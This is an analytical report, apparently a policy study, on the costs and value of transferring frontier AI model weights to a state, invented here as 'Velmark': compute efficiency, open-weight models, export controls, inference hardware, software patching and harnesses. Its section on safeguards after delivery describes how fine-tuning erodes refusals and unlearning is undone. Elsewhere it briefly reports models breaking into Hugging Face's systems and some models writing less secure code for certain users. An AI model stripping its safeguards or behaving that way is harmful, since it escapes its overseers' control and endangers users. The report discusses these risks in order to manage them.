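Followers usually need less computing power than the leader did. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher six and a half months later with 5.8 × 10²⁴, about 86 times fewer. The Grok figure is speculative, and comparing two models can mislead. DeepSeek-V3 beat the original GPT-4 21 months later with about a sixth of the computing power, a saving of less than threefold a year.

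Estimates of the general rate disagree just as widely. In 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance fell roughly threefold a year. Late in 2025 Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, put the fall at 16- to 60-fold a year. The first estimate covers models up to 2023 and only the main stage of training. Scher's covers newer models and includes the later stages of training, where much of the recent progress has happened.

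Comparing Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5 gives a rough test of the two estimates. Epoch AI's figures, which are speculative for GPT-5, imply that Kimi K2.5 used about one-eleventh of the computing power, and it came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months. If efficiency improves threefold a year, an elevenfold reduction takes a little over two years; if it improves sixtyfold, the reduction takes about seven months. General improvements at the slower rate therefore can't explain a lag of four to six months by themselves. Either the faster estimate is more accurate, or followers are getting help from the leaders.

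One form of help is distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Those answers already reflect approaches that succeed, so the follower can skip much of the expensive trial and error. It needs only hosted access to the stronger model, not its weights, so the lag depends partly on what the leaders choose to sell.

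A recipient with modifiable weights could query the model without limit, with no host to notice a suspicious pattern and close the account. If the answers reached an open-weight developer, O(t) would rise faster. If anyone published the weights, O(t) would reach w that day and the exclusive value would fall to zero for every recipient. A supplier that promised the same weights to twenty states would be relying on all twenty to keep them secret.

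Prices are falling too. In *The Price of Progress* (November 2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the cost of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. Much of the saving comes from newer, more efficient models, so the owner of an old one doesn't automatically receive it.

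In its cyber tests, AISI compared costs on the tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which matched it on narrow tasks, cost $0.28. These are the developers' list prices, which include Anthropic's profit margin, so a state running Opus 4.5 on its own machines would not face the same 45-to-1 ratio. But even a modest difference could lead Velmark to abandon its transferred model before an open one overtook it, because a slightly weaker model that costs a tenth as much can read ten times as much grid software for the same money.

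### When open models stop being a substitute

The formula assumes that somebody keeps publishing good weights. Most of the leading published weights in 2026 come from China, and in October China's government proposed adding advanced AI to its list of controlled exports. The draft covers 23 AI technologies. According to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, its thresholds include 2 trillion parameters (individual weights), 10²⁶ training operations and a place in the world's top ten. The public had until 15 November to comment, but a duty to register exports took effect immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for such an interim duty in earlier revisions of the list.

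Open releases could continue under the draft. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and promises simplified licences for other open-source exports. The controls would also not cover access through websites and APIs. If officials used the licences to hold back the largest models, foreign users would have only hosted access to them.

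Some developers became more cautious before there was a final rule. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen without weights. American releases are not a dependable replacement. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes them as voluntary one-offs that nobody can plan around. Some also worry about restrictions in the United States itself. In December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance was lobbying to keep open weights available. An international AI agreement might also limit open releases.

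A guarantee of closed weights works as insurance against all these risks, but it covers less than it seems to. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. O(t) can therefore stop rising but can't fall, at least for a state that has saved its copies.

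If open releases stop s months after the release of the model that Velmark received, the exclusive value stays at g(L − s) points permanently. With the numbers used above, that is 5 points if releases stop on the first day, 3.75 if they stop after one month, and nothing if they stop after four. Weights delivered in 2026 would give Velmark no protection against a ban in 2028, because the free models released in 2027 would already be better.

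If the supplier handed over the world's best model a year after the ban had stopped open releases, its lead over open models would be 1.25 × (4 + 12) = 20 points. It therefore matters to Velmark whether "existing weights" means those trained by the day the treaty is signed or by the day Velmark asks for delivery. Under the first definition, Velmark would gain nothing by postponing delivery.

A crackdown on distillation would lengthen the lag without ending open releases. The Manhattan Institute reports that the leading US laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much a crackdown would slow the improvement of open models. If the lag doubled to eight months, the lead on release day would also double, to 10 points, as would the length of the window.

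Some recipients will refuse to run a Chinese model whatever its score. The same think tank, which is campaigning for more American open releases, cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier to hijack than American ones, and in which several wrote less secure code for some users than for others. For such a state, O(t) should include only the open models it is willing to use, and this restriction can make a large difference. When Los Alamos announced o3 in August 2025, the July version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was 1.5 points behind it on Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, and OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, was 6.5 points behind. A US weapons laboratory presumably would not install Qwen, so the 6.5-point gap is the relevant one.

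Many governments won't be that selective. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack*, written after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, notes that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most cyber-capable American models. It concludes that open models may be the only realistic basis for most states' cyber defence in the near term.

The last exception is a model with an ability that no freely downloadable model offers. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every developer does this, the best open models could overtake Velmark's transferred weights on the general index but remain worse at finding flaws in the power grid. The transferred weights might then keep their exclusive value for that one task for years. But the supplier has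 the same reasons for caution as Tencent and Moonshot, so it may well remove the ability before delivery or insist on sealed weights.

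## The computing power needed to use the weights

Velmark needs chips to run model weights, whether it receives them under a treaty or downloads them for free. One or two servers can run a single copy of a large model for a few dozen officials. Serving most of Velmark's adults would take hundreds of the newest chips or thousands of older ones, and the country would have to keep replacing them.

### From prompt to answer

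Large models run on accelerators, processors that do many multiplications at once. Most come from the US company NVIDIA, and engineers usually call them GPUs. Each accelerator has its own fast memory. The operator copies the weights from disk into that memory, spreads them over several accelerators if one can't hold them all, and leaves them there while the service runs.

When a prompt arrives, the chips process all its tokens together and store some intermediate results for each one in the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"). Without this cache, the chips would have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. For each token of the answer, the chips read the weights from memory, use them with the cache to compute the token, and add an entry to the cache.

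When serving only one user, the chips spend most of their time fetching weights and little calculating. Operators therefore answer many users in one batch, so that a single read of the weights produces a token for each of them. A larger batch produces more tokens per second, but each user waits a little longer and every conversation needs its own cache.

Two rules of thumb give the size of the job:

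memory for the weights = parameters × bytes per parameter

operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The parameters are the individual weights. The factor of 2 is there because each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition.

Closed developers rarely publish the size of their models, so the example here is an open-weight model, Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral released on 29 October 2026. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active. The model is a "mixture of experts", with most of its weights divided among separate sub-networks called experts. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, each token uses four of the 128 experts, plus one that is always active. Processing a token therefore takes only 2 × 52 billion = 104 billion operations. The model still needs as much memory as other trillion-parameter models,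 because the next token may use any of the experts.

### Fitting the weights into memory

At one byte per parameter, the weights of Mistral Large 4 take up 1.05 terabytes. NVIDIA's H200, a common accelerator, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. In principle, the weights fit, with 78 gigabytes left over.

In practice, the weights leave too little memory free on one eight-chip server for it to be useful. The technology blog Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that the published files total 1.06 terabytes, and that the instructions for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, put the load at about 128 gibibytes (137 gigabytes) per chip. Each chip has 141 gigabytes, so almost no memory is left for users' conversations. The instructions therefore list the one-byte version as confirmed only on two such servers,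 or 16 chips. If Velmark's officials relied on the first rule of thumb alone, they would buy half the hardware they needed.

The size of the cache depends on the model's design. In a standard design, each token of a conversation takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The factor of 2 accounts for the keys and the values. A hypothetical but realistic model might have 80 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and one byte per number. It would need about 164 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 262,144 tokens (about the length of one long book) would fill 43 gigabytes. vLLM's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* describes this memory limit in a smaller model. That model's weights take up about 134 gigabytes, so they fit on a single B200, a newer NVIDIA chip with 180 gigabytes of memory, but leave little room for the cache of a conversation that long.

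Velmark could save memory by storing each weight less precisely:

| Version of Mistral Large 4 | Size of the weights | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits (one byte) per parameter | 1.06 TB | 16 H200s, or 8 of the newer B300s |
| About 4 bits | 610 GB | 8 B200s |
| About 1 bit | 233 GB | A desktop computer with 256 GB of memory |

According to Digital Matters, Mistral found no loss of accuracy in the 4-bit version on the tests it lists. Heavier compression does reduce quality. Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions, says in its guide *Mistral Large 4* that the smallest one retains 91% of "top-1 accuracy", which appears to measure how often the compressed model's first choice of token matches the original's. A different token isn't necessarily worse, but in a task of thousands of steps there are many chances for a bad one.

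A ministry could keep and run a trillion-parameter model on a single desktop computer. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) reports that Large 4 runs on one Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about 15 tokens a second. Running continuously, that computer would produce about 1.3 million tokens a day.

### Serving five million people

Suppose that 5 million of Velmark's nine million people use the model every day, and that each of them gets through 20,000 tokens of questions, documents and answers (roughly 15,000 words). Then

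5 million × 20,000 = 100 billion tokens a day

100 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.16 million tokens a second

It would take about 77,000 of the Apple computers to keep up.

The second rule of thumb gives a minimum for proper accelerators. At 104 billion operations per token, the country needs 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. An H200 can in theory do about 2 × 10¹⁵ at one-byte precision, so 60 chips would be enough if they were never idle. In practice, they are idle much of the time while weights arrive from memory and results arrive from other chips, so a realistic estimate has to start from measured throughput.

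NVIDIA reports that Mistral Large 3, the previous model, produced over 5 million tokens a second per megawatt on racks of GB200 chips while each user received 40 tokens a second. NVIDIA says this is up to ten times what the H200 achieves. Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active. Large 4 has 1.27 times as many active parameters, so dividing Large 3's throughput by 1.27 gives a crude estimate for Large 4.

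| | GB200 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Large 3, tokens per second per megawatt | 5 million | 500,000 |
| Large 4, after the adjustment | 3.9 million | 390,000 |
| Power for 1.16 million tokens a second | 0.3 MW | 2.9 MW |
| Chips, if demand is even all day | about 160 | about 2,300 |
| Chips, if the busiest hour has three times the average demand | about 490 | about 6,800 |

The chip counts assume that each GB200 draws 1.8 kilowatts and each H200 1.3, including its share of the server.

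NVIDIA sells these chips, so its figures are probably close to the best anyone could get. The H200 column roughly agrees with one user's test. CNews' *Nodul запустила DeepSeek V4.1 Flash на 2 видеокартах вместо 8* (2026) reports that Nodul, a Russian software company, ran a smaller Chinese model on two H200s and served 20 programming sessions at once at a median of 36.4 tokens a second each. That is about 360 tokens a second per chip, compared with the roughly 500 implied by the table.

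The GB200 column looks optimistic for an ordinary buyer. Digital Matters calculates that a rented server with eight current chips would have to produce about 17,000 output tokens a second, around the clock, to match Mistral's price of $2.10 per million. It concludes that Mistral's service is much cheaper, which implies that real servers produce far fewer than 17,000. Even at that rate, Velmark would need 68 servers, or about 540 chips, if demand were spread evenly, and over 1,600 chips for the busiest hour.

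At Mistral's prices, 100 billion tokens a day would cost about $77 million a year if they were all output. If three quarters were input, at $0.70 per million, the cost would be $38 million. Velmark can't match this on its own machines because it has to pay all day for the servers it needs in its busiest hour. The break-even figure implies a rent of about $1.1 million a year for each server, so the 204 servers for peak demand would cost roughly $230 million. A national system that keeps its data at home mostly can't sell its idle hours to customers in other time zones, as a commercial host can.

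Electricity is a small part of the cost. Running the H200 fleet at full power all year would use about 77 gigawatt-hours, which would cost under $8 million at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, excluding cooling. A country of nine million people can supply the nine megawatts this requires, but it would have difficulty getting the chips.

### More tokens for each task

The estimate of 20,000 tokens a day suits people who ask questions and read answers. Newer uses take more tokens, because reasoning models write long working notes before they answer, and agents carry out a task in many steps, rereading files and their own earlier work.

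Models can get better results from unchanged weights by using more computing power. Mistral Large 4, for example, has three reasoning modes, and Mistral recommends the highest for the hardest problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 4.4 ECI points from extended reasoning, equal to about three and a half months of progress at the frontier, though extra effort didn't always improve GPT-5's scores.

A recipient short of chips could lose most of its advantage this way. If Velmark had to run the transferred weights without extended reasoning, and they lost as much as Sonnet 4.5 does, a 5-point lead over the best free model would shrink to less than a point. The same shortage would hold back a free model of the same size. But if the free model were much smaller, Velmark could run it with extended reasoning and might get better answers from it than from the transferred weights.

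Velmark can also run the same task several times and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In the earlier invented example of flaws hidden in grid software, o3 had an expected score of 7% and GPT-6 Astra one of 80%. If those were success rates for single, independent attempts, o3 would need about 22 attempts to reach 80%, and an agency with old weights and many chips could keep up with a rival that had new weights and few chips. But a model tends to fail on the same problems each time, so o3 would need more than 22 attempts, and it would never find some flaws however often it tried. Someone must also be able to tell which attempt worked, which is easy for an attack that either gains access or fails but hard for a legal opinion.

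Agents raise demand the most. Mistral's comparison of coding agents on an Artificial Analysis index reports tokens per task in millions. A task that takes 5 million tokens uses as many as 250 of Velmark's daily users do in a day. If 1% of the 5 million users gave an agent one such task a day, they would add 250 billion tokens a day to the existing 100 billion.

The extra load on the chips would be smaller than that, because much of the text an agent reads is still in the cache from an earlier reading. Mistral charges a tenth of its normal input price for cached tokens. Models also differ in how much they write. Mistral says Large 4 scores about the same on the index as GLM-5.3 with 47% fewer tokens per task. Tokens per task could therefore matter as much to a recipient as a point or two of capability.

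### How long the chips last

Stored weights can stay intact for decades if someone maintains the disks, but the chips needed to run them break. In 2024 Meta published a log of 54 days of training on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips. Faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times, and faults in their memory interrupted it another 72 times. That is a rate of about 9 faults per 100 chips per year. Some chips presumably worked again after a restart, so the rate of permanent loss should be lower.

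If Velmark lost 9% of its chips every year and could replace none, it would still have 75% after three years and 62% after five. It could cover three years of such losses by initially buying a third more chips than it needed. It would also need spare power supplies, network parts and cooling pumps, and staff who could fit them.

Large cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six years, but chips can run for longer. Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer’s $9,450 private AI server of 12 used Nvidia V100s* describes a machine that Nick Mermiges, a lawyer, built from second-hand chips of a type dating from 2018. It runs DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a 2026 model, at up to 184 tokens a second on code. The old chips have no circuits for the model's 4-bit numbers, so software has to unpack each number before the chips can use it. With a very long document loaded, the machine takes 58 seconds to start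 answering, a delay that may not bother one lawyer but would be a problem for a tax office with a queue.

Chips, like weights, fall behind newer ones. vLLM's developers and NVIDIA (2026) reported that each chip in NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin, delivers 7.8 times the throughput of a GB200 on an agent workload. Velmark's GB200s would produce as many tokens as before, but a rival with the same number of new chips could use several times as many tokens on each task and so get better answers from the same weights.

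Better software, however, can get more speed from the same chips. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that in one round of an industry benchmark, software improvements alone raised speeds by about 20% on AMD's chips and by 20 to 85% on NVIDIA's. That benchmark measures training, so the gains for inference may differ. Nodul's engineers achieved a much larger speedup on their two H200s, whose memory was slightly too small for the weights. They kept the most frequently used experts in the chips' memory and moved the rest to the server's slower main memory, which raised the speed from 5.4 to 36.4 tokens a second per session.

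A gain like that usually comes once. Nodul had started from a poor arrangement, and a fleet that already ran well would gain less. The best placement of experts also depends on the workload, so Velmark could not simply copy Nodul's. It would have to measure which experts the model used for Velmark's own tax letters and grid software.

### Export licences and rented machines

Velmark has to replace any chip it can't repair with one from abroad, and the US government can require a licence for the most advanced ones. US policy has changed quickly. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended its licence requirements for advanced AI chips from China to more than 40 other countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw that rule, days before companies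 had to comply. A recipient that planned its purchases around any of these policies would soon have had to revise its plans.

A treaty could promise replacement chips as well as weights, but in a serious dispute the supplier's government could withhold chips as easily as a successor model. Storing spare chips inside the recipient country is safer, but it leaves expensive hardware unused while it loses value.

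Velmark could rent computing power instead. In *Import Imperatives*, an essay on how middle powers should obtain AI, Anton Leicht recommends spreading inference over several providers and mentions the Gulf, Norway and local data centres run by large cloud companies. If one provider raised its prices or ran short of capacity, Velmark could move its weights to another.

This protects Velmark well against a single company but less well against the US government. According to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI site, US firms controlled nearly three quarters of the world's AI computing power in October 2025, China 15% and Europe 5%. A data centre in Norway may belong to a US company or depend on US licences for its next delivery of chips. The supplier of closed weights may also forbid Velmark to load them on machines in a third country, because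 someone could steal them from any extra site, a restriction that doesn't apply to free models.

### Whether a state can stockpile capability

Leicht writes that "you can't stockpile AI capability". He is describing a country that buys inference from abroad and has no reserve to draw on when its supplier diverts scarce chips to its own training runs or domestic customers. He adds that enough domestic computing power makes this risk much easier to avoid, at a high cost, so he isn't making this claim about a state that owns both chips and weights.

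The comparison with an oil reserve only partly applies to computing power. A country can save oil it doesn't burn, but it can't save the computing time it loses when a chip stands idle. Velmark can store the equipment that produces answers, so its position is closer to owning a power station than an oil reserve. Unlike most power station owners, though, it doesn't have to keep paying the supplier for fuel, since the weights don't run out.

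One reply to Leicht is that this equipment is cheap because running a model takes far less of it than training one. The difference is very large for a single copy of the model. Mistral used about 3,000 H200s to train Large 3, according to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*. Mistral says that one server with eight H200s can run it.

The difference between the chips needed to train a model and to run it is smaller when the model serves a whole country. Gerke reports in *Large 4* that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB200. Velmark would need between 490 and 1,600 chips of that generation for its busiest hour, or two to eight times fewer. Over time, running a model can also take as much computation as training it. A common approximation is 6 operations per active parameter per token for the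 main stage of training and 2 for inference. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, inference would match the computation of that stage after 45 trillion tokens, which Velmark would reach in 450 days at 100 billion a day. The gap in chips is wider for companies that train on far larger fleets, such as the Colossus 2 data centre, which Hardwareluxx puts at 550,000 chips. Their models may also take more computation to run, but the companies don't publish the model sizes needed to check.

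A rich middle-sized state could acquire several thousand chips. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000, more than three times the number of H200s Velmark would need in its busiest hour. So Velmark could stockpile enough chips to keep its chat service running through a cut-off of several years, as long as people kept using the model in the same way.

They probably won't. If demand for tokens doubled every year as more offices started using agents, it would be eight times as high after three years, while the fleet would have shrunk to 75% of its original size. Velmark could then meet about 9% of demand, or 19% if better software had doubled the output of each chip. Chip failures alone would have reduced its service by only a quarter. Leicht's claim is therefore nearly right for a growing economy, even one that owns its chips and weights.

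It is wrong for a few chosen uses. If Velmark's cyber agency ran 200 agent tasks a day at 5 million tokens each, it would need a billion tokens a day, or 1% of the national chat load. On the H200 estimate, that would require 23 chips. Since Large 4 needs chips in groups of 16, the agency would buy 32, plus another 32 for a full set of spares. Leicht himself recommends secure domestic computing for national security work. Velmark could pay for a system of this size and store the spares in one room.

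## Maintaining weights without the developer

Velmark's cyber agency may have 32 chips, a full set of spares and someone to change the cooling pumps, but the developer of a hosted model also does a lot of work on it after release. The developer trains new versions with more recent knowledge, repairs the programs that run the model, retrains the filters around it, and improves the tools and instructions it works with. Hosted users get most of this without noticing. After a one-time transfer, Velmark has to do these jobs itself, and some are much easier to take over than others.

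### Knowledge that stops at the training cut-off

A model's weights contain nothing about events after its training cut-off, the date on which its training data ends. If Velmark's parliament changes a tax rate in 2028, a model trained in 2026 will keep writing fluent letters that state the old rate.

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a program searches a store of current documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. This should work well for tax letters, because the office knows in advance which rules each letter depends on and can attach them.

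Computer code is a harder case because programmers build on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions, and maintainers keep renaming, changing and removing those functions. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 such changes from versions released after December 2023, which was past the training cut-off of most of the 11 models they tested. For example, the SciPy library removed its histogram function and directed users to a similar one in another library, NumPy. The researchers asked each model to write short programs that used the changed functions correctly.

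When the prompt contained only a short note about the change, the models adopted it at least partly in about 75% of cases, and 42.55% of the resulting programs ran. With the full documentation in the prompt, 66.36% ran. Prompting the models to reason first or check their work afterwards added about 11 points. The paper defines these run rates to exclude programs that ignored the change, so with the note alone, probably closer to 32% of all attempts ran.

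The models in that experiment included CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, which were weak by 2026 standards, so a transferred frontier model should do better. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 29 versions of three Python libraries. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on those that had not. Giving the models the right documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but telling them which version to write for made no measurable difference.

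A recent training cut-off would not remove this problem, because the training data mixes code from many versions without clearly marking which version each piece belongs to. Cipollone and colleagues found that the models did worst on the newest versions, and that closeness to the cut-off did not explain the decline. Velmark's model would mix up old versions in the same way and would have no information about versions released after its training.

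Retrieval also depends on the model starting a search. A coding agent may write hundreds of library calls in one pass, and it looks up documentation only when it detects a gap. Outdated calls often still run, so nothing triggers a search. Velmark's engineers could instead write a small program that reads a project's list of library versions, attaches the matching documentation every time, and runs the finished code to check that it works. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports on a similar system that combines retrieval with automatic checks. The system improved every model tested, and open-weight models gained most. Weaker models needed more rounds of correction, which means more tokens per task, and Velmark may already be short of chips.

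Velmark could instead keep its own software on library versions covered by the model's training data. Large projects often postpone upgrades anyway. But old versions accumulate known security holes, and a model can't warn about holes discovered after its training cut-off. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites an experiment in which models recommended outdated functions even where safer ones existed, mainly because their training data was old.

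A recipient can use retrieval to give the model new facts without the supplier, provided it keeps the document store current. An isolated installation needs regular deliveries of new laws, manuals and security notices. Retrieval suits knowledge that fits on a few pages. It probably helps less when a whole field has changed its methods, because the model would have to learn the new methods from the prompt each time.

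### A flaw in the serving software

The programs that run a model need repairs too. vLLM, the open-source serving program whose instructions list the hardware for Mistral Large 4, had a serious flaw in early 2026 in how it handled images and video. Combined with a second flaw elsewhere, it could let an attacker run code on the server. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the flaw affected every version from 0.8.3 until it was fixed in 0.14.1.

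The flaw's public number was reserved on 9 January and published on 2 February (Lutra Security, 2026). The flaw's severity score was 9.8 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates it critical because an attacker could exploit it without a login or a mistake by a user. A day after publication, an assessment in the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), listed no known exploitation.

The warning spread without help from the developers of the models that vLLM runs. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed the flaw on the day of publication in *CVE-2026-22778* (2026). Chainguard, a company that repackages open-source software, issued its own notice, *CGA-86m7-jvmf-2w7h* (2026), on 6 February. Velmark's own cybersecurity institute could have passed on the warning even if the country had fallen out with its AI supplier.

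Installing the repair takes more work on a server with no internet connection. An engineer at a connected machine compares the warning with the agency's record of installed versions. If the agency is affected, she downloads the new release and every library it depends on. She checks the files' digital signatures or checksums for tampering, scans the files for malicious code, and carries them inside on a disk. She installs them on a spare server and runs a fixed set of prompts to check that the model still loads, answers as before and runs as fast. Then she updates the main machines and keeps the old version in case something breaks.

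This is less urgent on an isolated server, which an attacker on the internet can't reach directly, but it is still necessary. The flaw required no login, so anyone on the agency's internal network could have tried to exploit it.

The first repair was also incomplete. An advisory in GitLab's database reports that newer parts of vLLM contained the same mistake, which was still in the latest code on 26 May. An engineer who had carried version 0.14.1 into the room in February would have had to return with another update.

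Old versions also turn out to have flaws that nobody knew about at release. The security tracker of NixOS, a version of the Linux operating system, lists one that let users get past vLLM's access-key check. It was present from version 0.3.0 until version 0.22.0, so the version with the February repair had it too. By August, fixing another flaw required version 0.26.0. If Velmark stayed on one version because it worked, its list of known flaws would keep growing, and the longer it postponed upgrading, the more changes it would face at once.

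GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists a fault that could, without any attacker, put part of one user's answer into the answer to another user in the same batch. A tax office could disclose a citizen's affairs this way even on a fully isolated network.

Velmark can do all this itself if public software supports its model. If a closed developer runs its models on its own program, the transfer would also have to include that program's source code, or enough documentation for Velmark's engineers to adapt vLLM. Fewer outsiders would look for flaws in a private program, and no foreign institute would publish warnings about it. Even public software may drop support for an old model or old chips in later versions. Velmark's engineers would then have to copy each fix into the older version themselves.

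### Safeguards after delivery

A holder of modifiable weights can run them without contacting anyone, and each copy is as good as the original. A supplier that discovers a dangerous weakness can't recall them, because every holder would have to agree to delete every copy. Hidden markings may help identify the source of a leaked copy, but they don't stop it from running.

Tse and colleagues point out that repairs reach released weights only if the holders choose to install them. If twenty states had held their own copies of Fable 5, Anthropic could have sent them the classifier it trained during the June suspension, but it could not have made them use it.

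Defences that aren't updated after delivery become less effective because people keep finding new ways around them, increasingly with the help of newer models. A supplier with millions of users sees many of these attempts and can train its classifiers on them, while Velmark sees only the attempts on its own system and whatever others publish.

Velmark's own improvements may also inadvertently weaken the refusals trained into the weights. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data eroded a model's safeguards. Attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models have also proved fragile, and in one case training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid them. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data is a more durable safeguard. But retrieval can bring that material back if the document store contains it, so the store that keeps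 the model up to date needs rules about what goes in.

Tse and colleagues wrote their November 2026 framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the developer Z.ai. It recommends that everyone who adapts, hosts or deploys an open model set up internal governance suited to that role, because the developer's controls don't transfer with the weights. It also recommends that hosting platforms and deployers check who users are and monitor what they do, as a closed developer does through its API.

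The framework is voluntary and describes developers' duties in much more detail than deployers'. According to the framework, nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies a released model and causes harm. Z.ai has an interest in an arrangement that lets it keep publishing weights while others monitor their use. Still, the developer can't see how people use downloaded weights.

The cyber agency can follow the recommendations easily because its users are a few dozen officials with government logins and it can store every prompt. Doing so would be harder for a chat service serving five million people, because Velmark would need filters that detect new attacks and staff to investigate abuse, and it would have to weigh that monitoring against its citizens' privacy. It could start with a published classifier, often called a guard model, and retrain it on the attacks it sees.

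The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi has shown that an institution outside the leading companies can build and test safeguards. *K2 Think V2* (2026) reports that the university's model refused 89.5% of requests to write software exploits and refused harmless requests much less often than its predecessor. The model did less well on privacy and physical safety, at 83%, and the university classed that risk as critical. MBZUAI ran these tests itself, and they measure known types of attack.

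### Better tools around the same weights

A recipient can also try to make a model more capable. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. In principle, a recipient can use many of these techniques on an old model.

The cheapest option is to change the scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions around a model, and leave the weights the same. A scaffold (or harness) controls what the model sees at each step, what it can do, such as running code, and which earlier work it can refer to.

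GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a model's score can depend on the harness, the software used to run it. The test consists of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models.

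The two headline scores come from different settings for reasoning effort. At equal effort, the gap is about 36 points at the maximum setting and wider at the lower ones:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The better harness was cheaper too. On games that the model solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens.

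OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again every time. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting moves, used compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

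OpenAI had a commercial reason to show that the official test underrated its models, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation. ARC Prize still reports both scores. It considers the Standard harness the fairer comparison between companies and believes a truly general AI should be able to manage with it.

OpenAI says it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, so the Provider Adapter harness mostly restored the conditions Astra was trained for. If Velmark received the weights without the harness or a description of it, the model might perform far below its published scores, and Velmark's engineers might not know why.

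Velmark could probably rebuild much of the developer's harness. With modifiable weights, the model's reasoning is generated on Velmark's own machines, where a program can save it and return it to the model at the next step. Summarising a long conversation is not difficult, though matching the format the developer used in training would take some experimenting. Outsiders have built useful harnesses before. ARC Prize describes one, PRO-LONG, that let Astra write and run code, including maze solvers and other tools for individual games.

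Even with a good harness, an old model may not match a new one. With OpenAI's preferred settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3%, well below Astra's 62.7% on the less favourable harness. Sol's score comes from the public games and Astra's from a set that ARC Prize keeps mostly private, but this difference probably favours Sol, which scored lower on the official leaderboard (7.8%) than on the public games. A large gain from fixing a bad harness is also hard to repeat, because the next improvement starts from a good one. ARC-AGI-3 rewards memory of earlier moves more than most office work does, so a better harness would improve Velmark's tax letters much less.

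### Training the weights further

Fine-tuning, unlike scaffolding, changes the weights, usually with a few thousand examples of the work the model should do. Continued training also changes the weights, but uses much more new text. It can move the training cut-off forward, although the model may lose some old skills unless engineers mix in older material.

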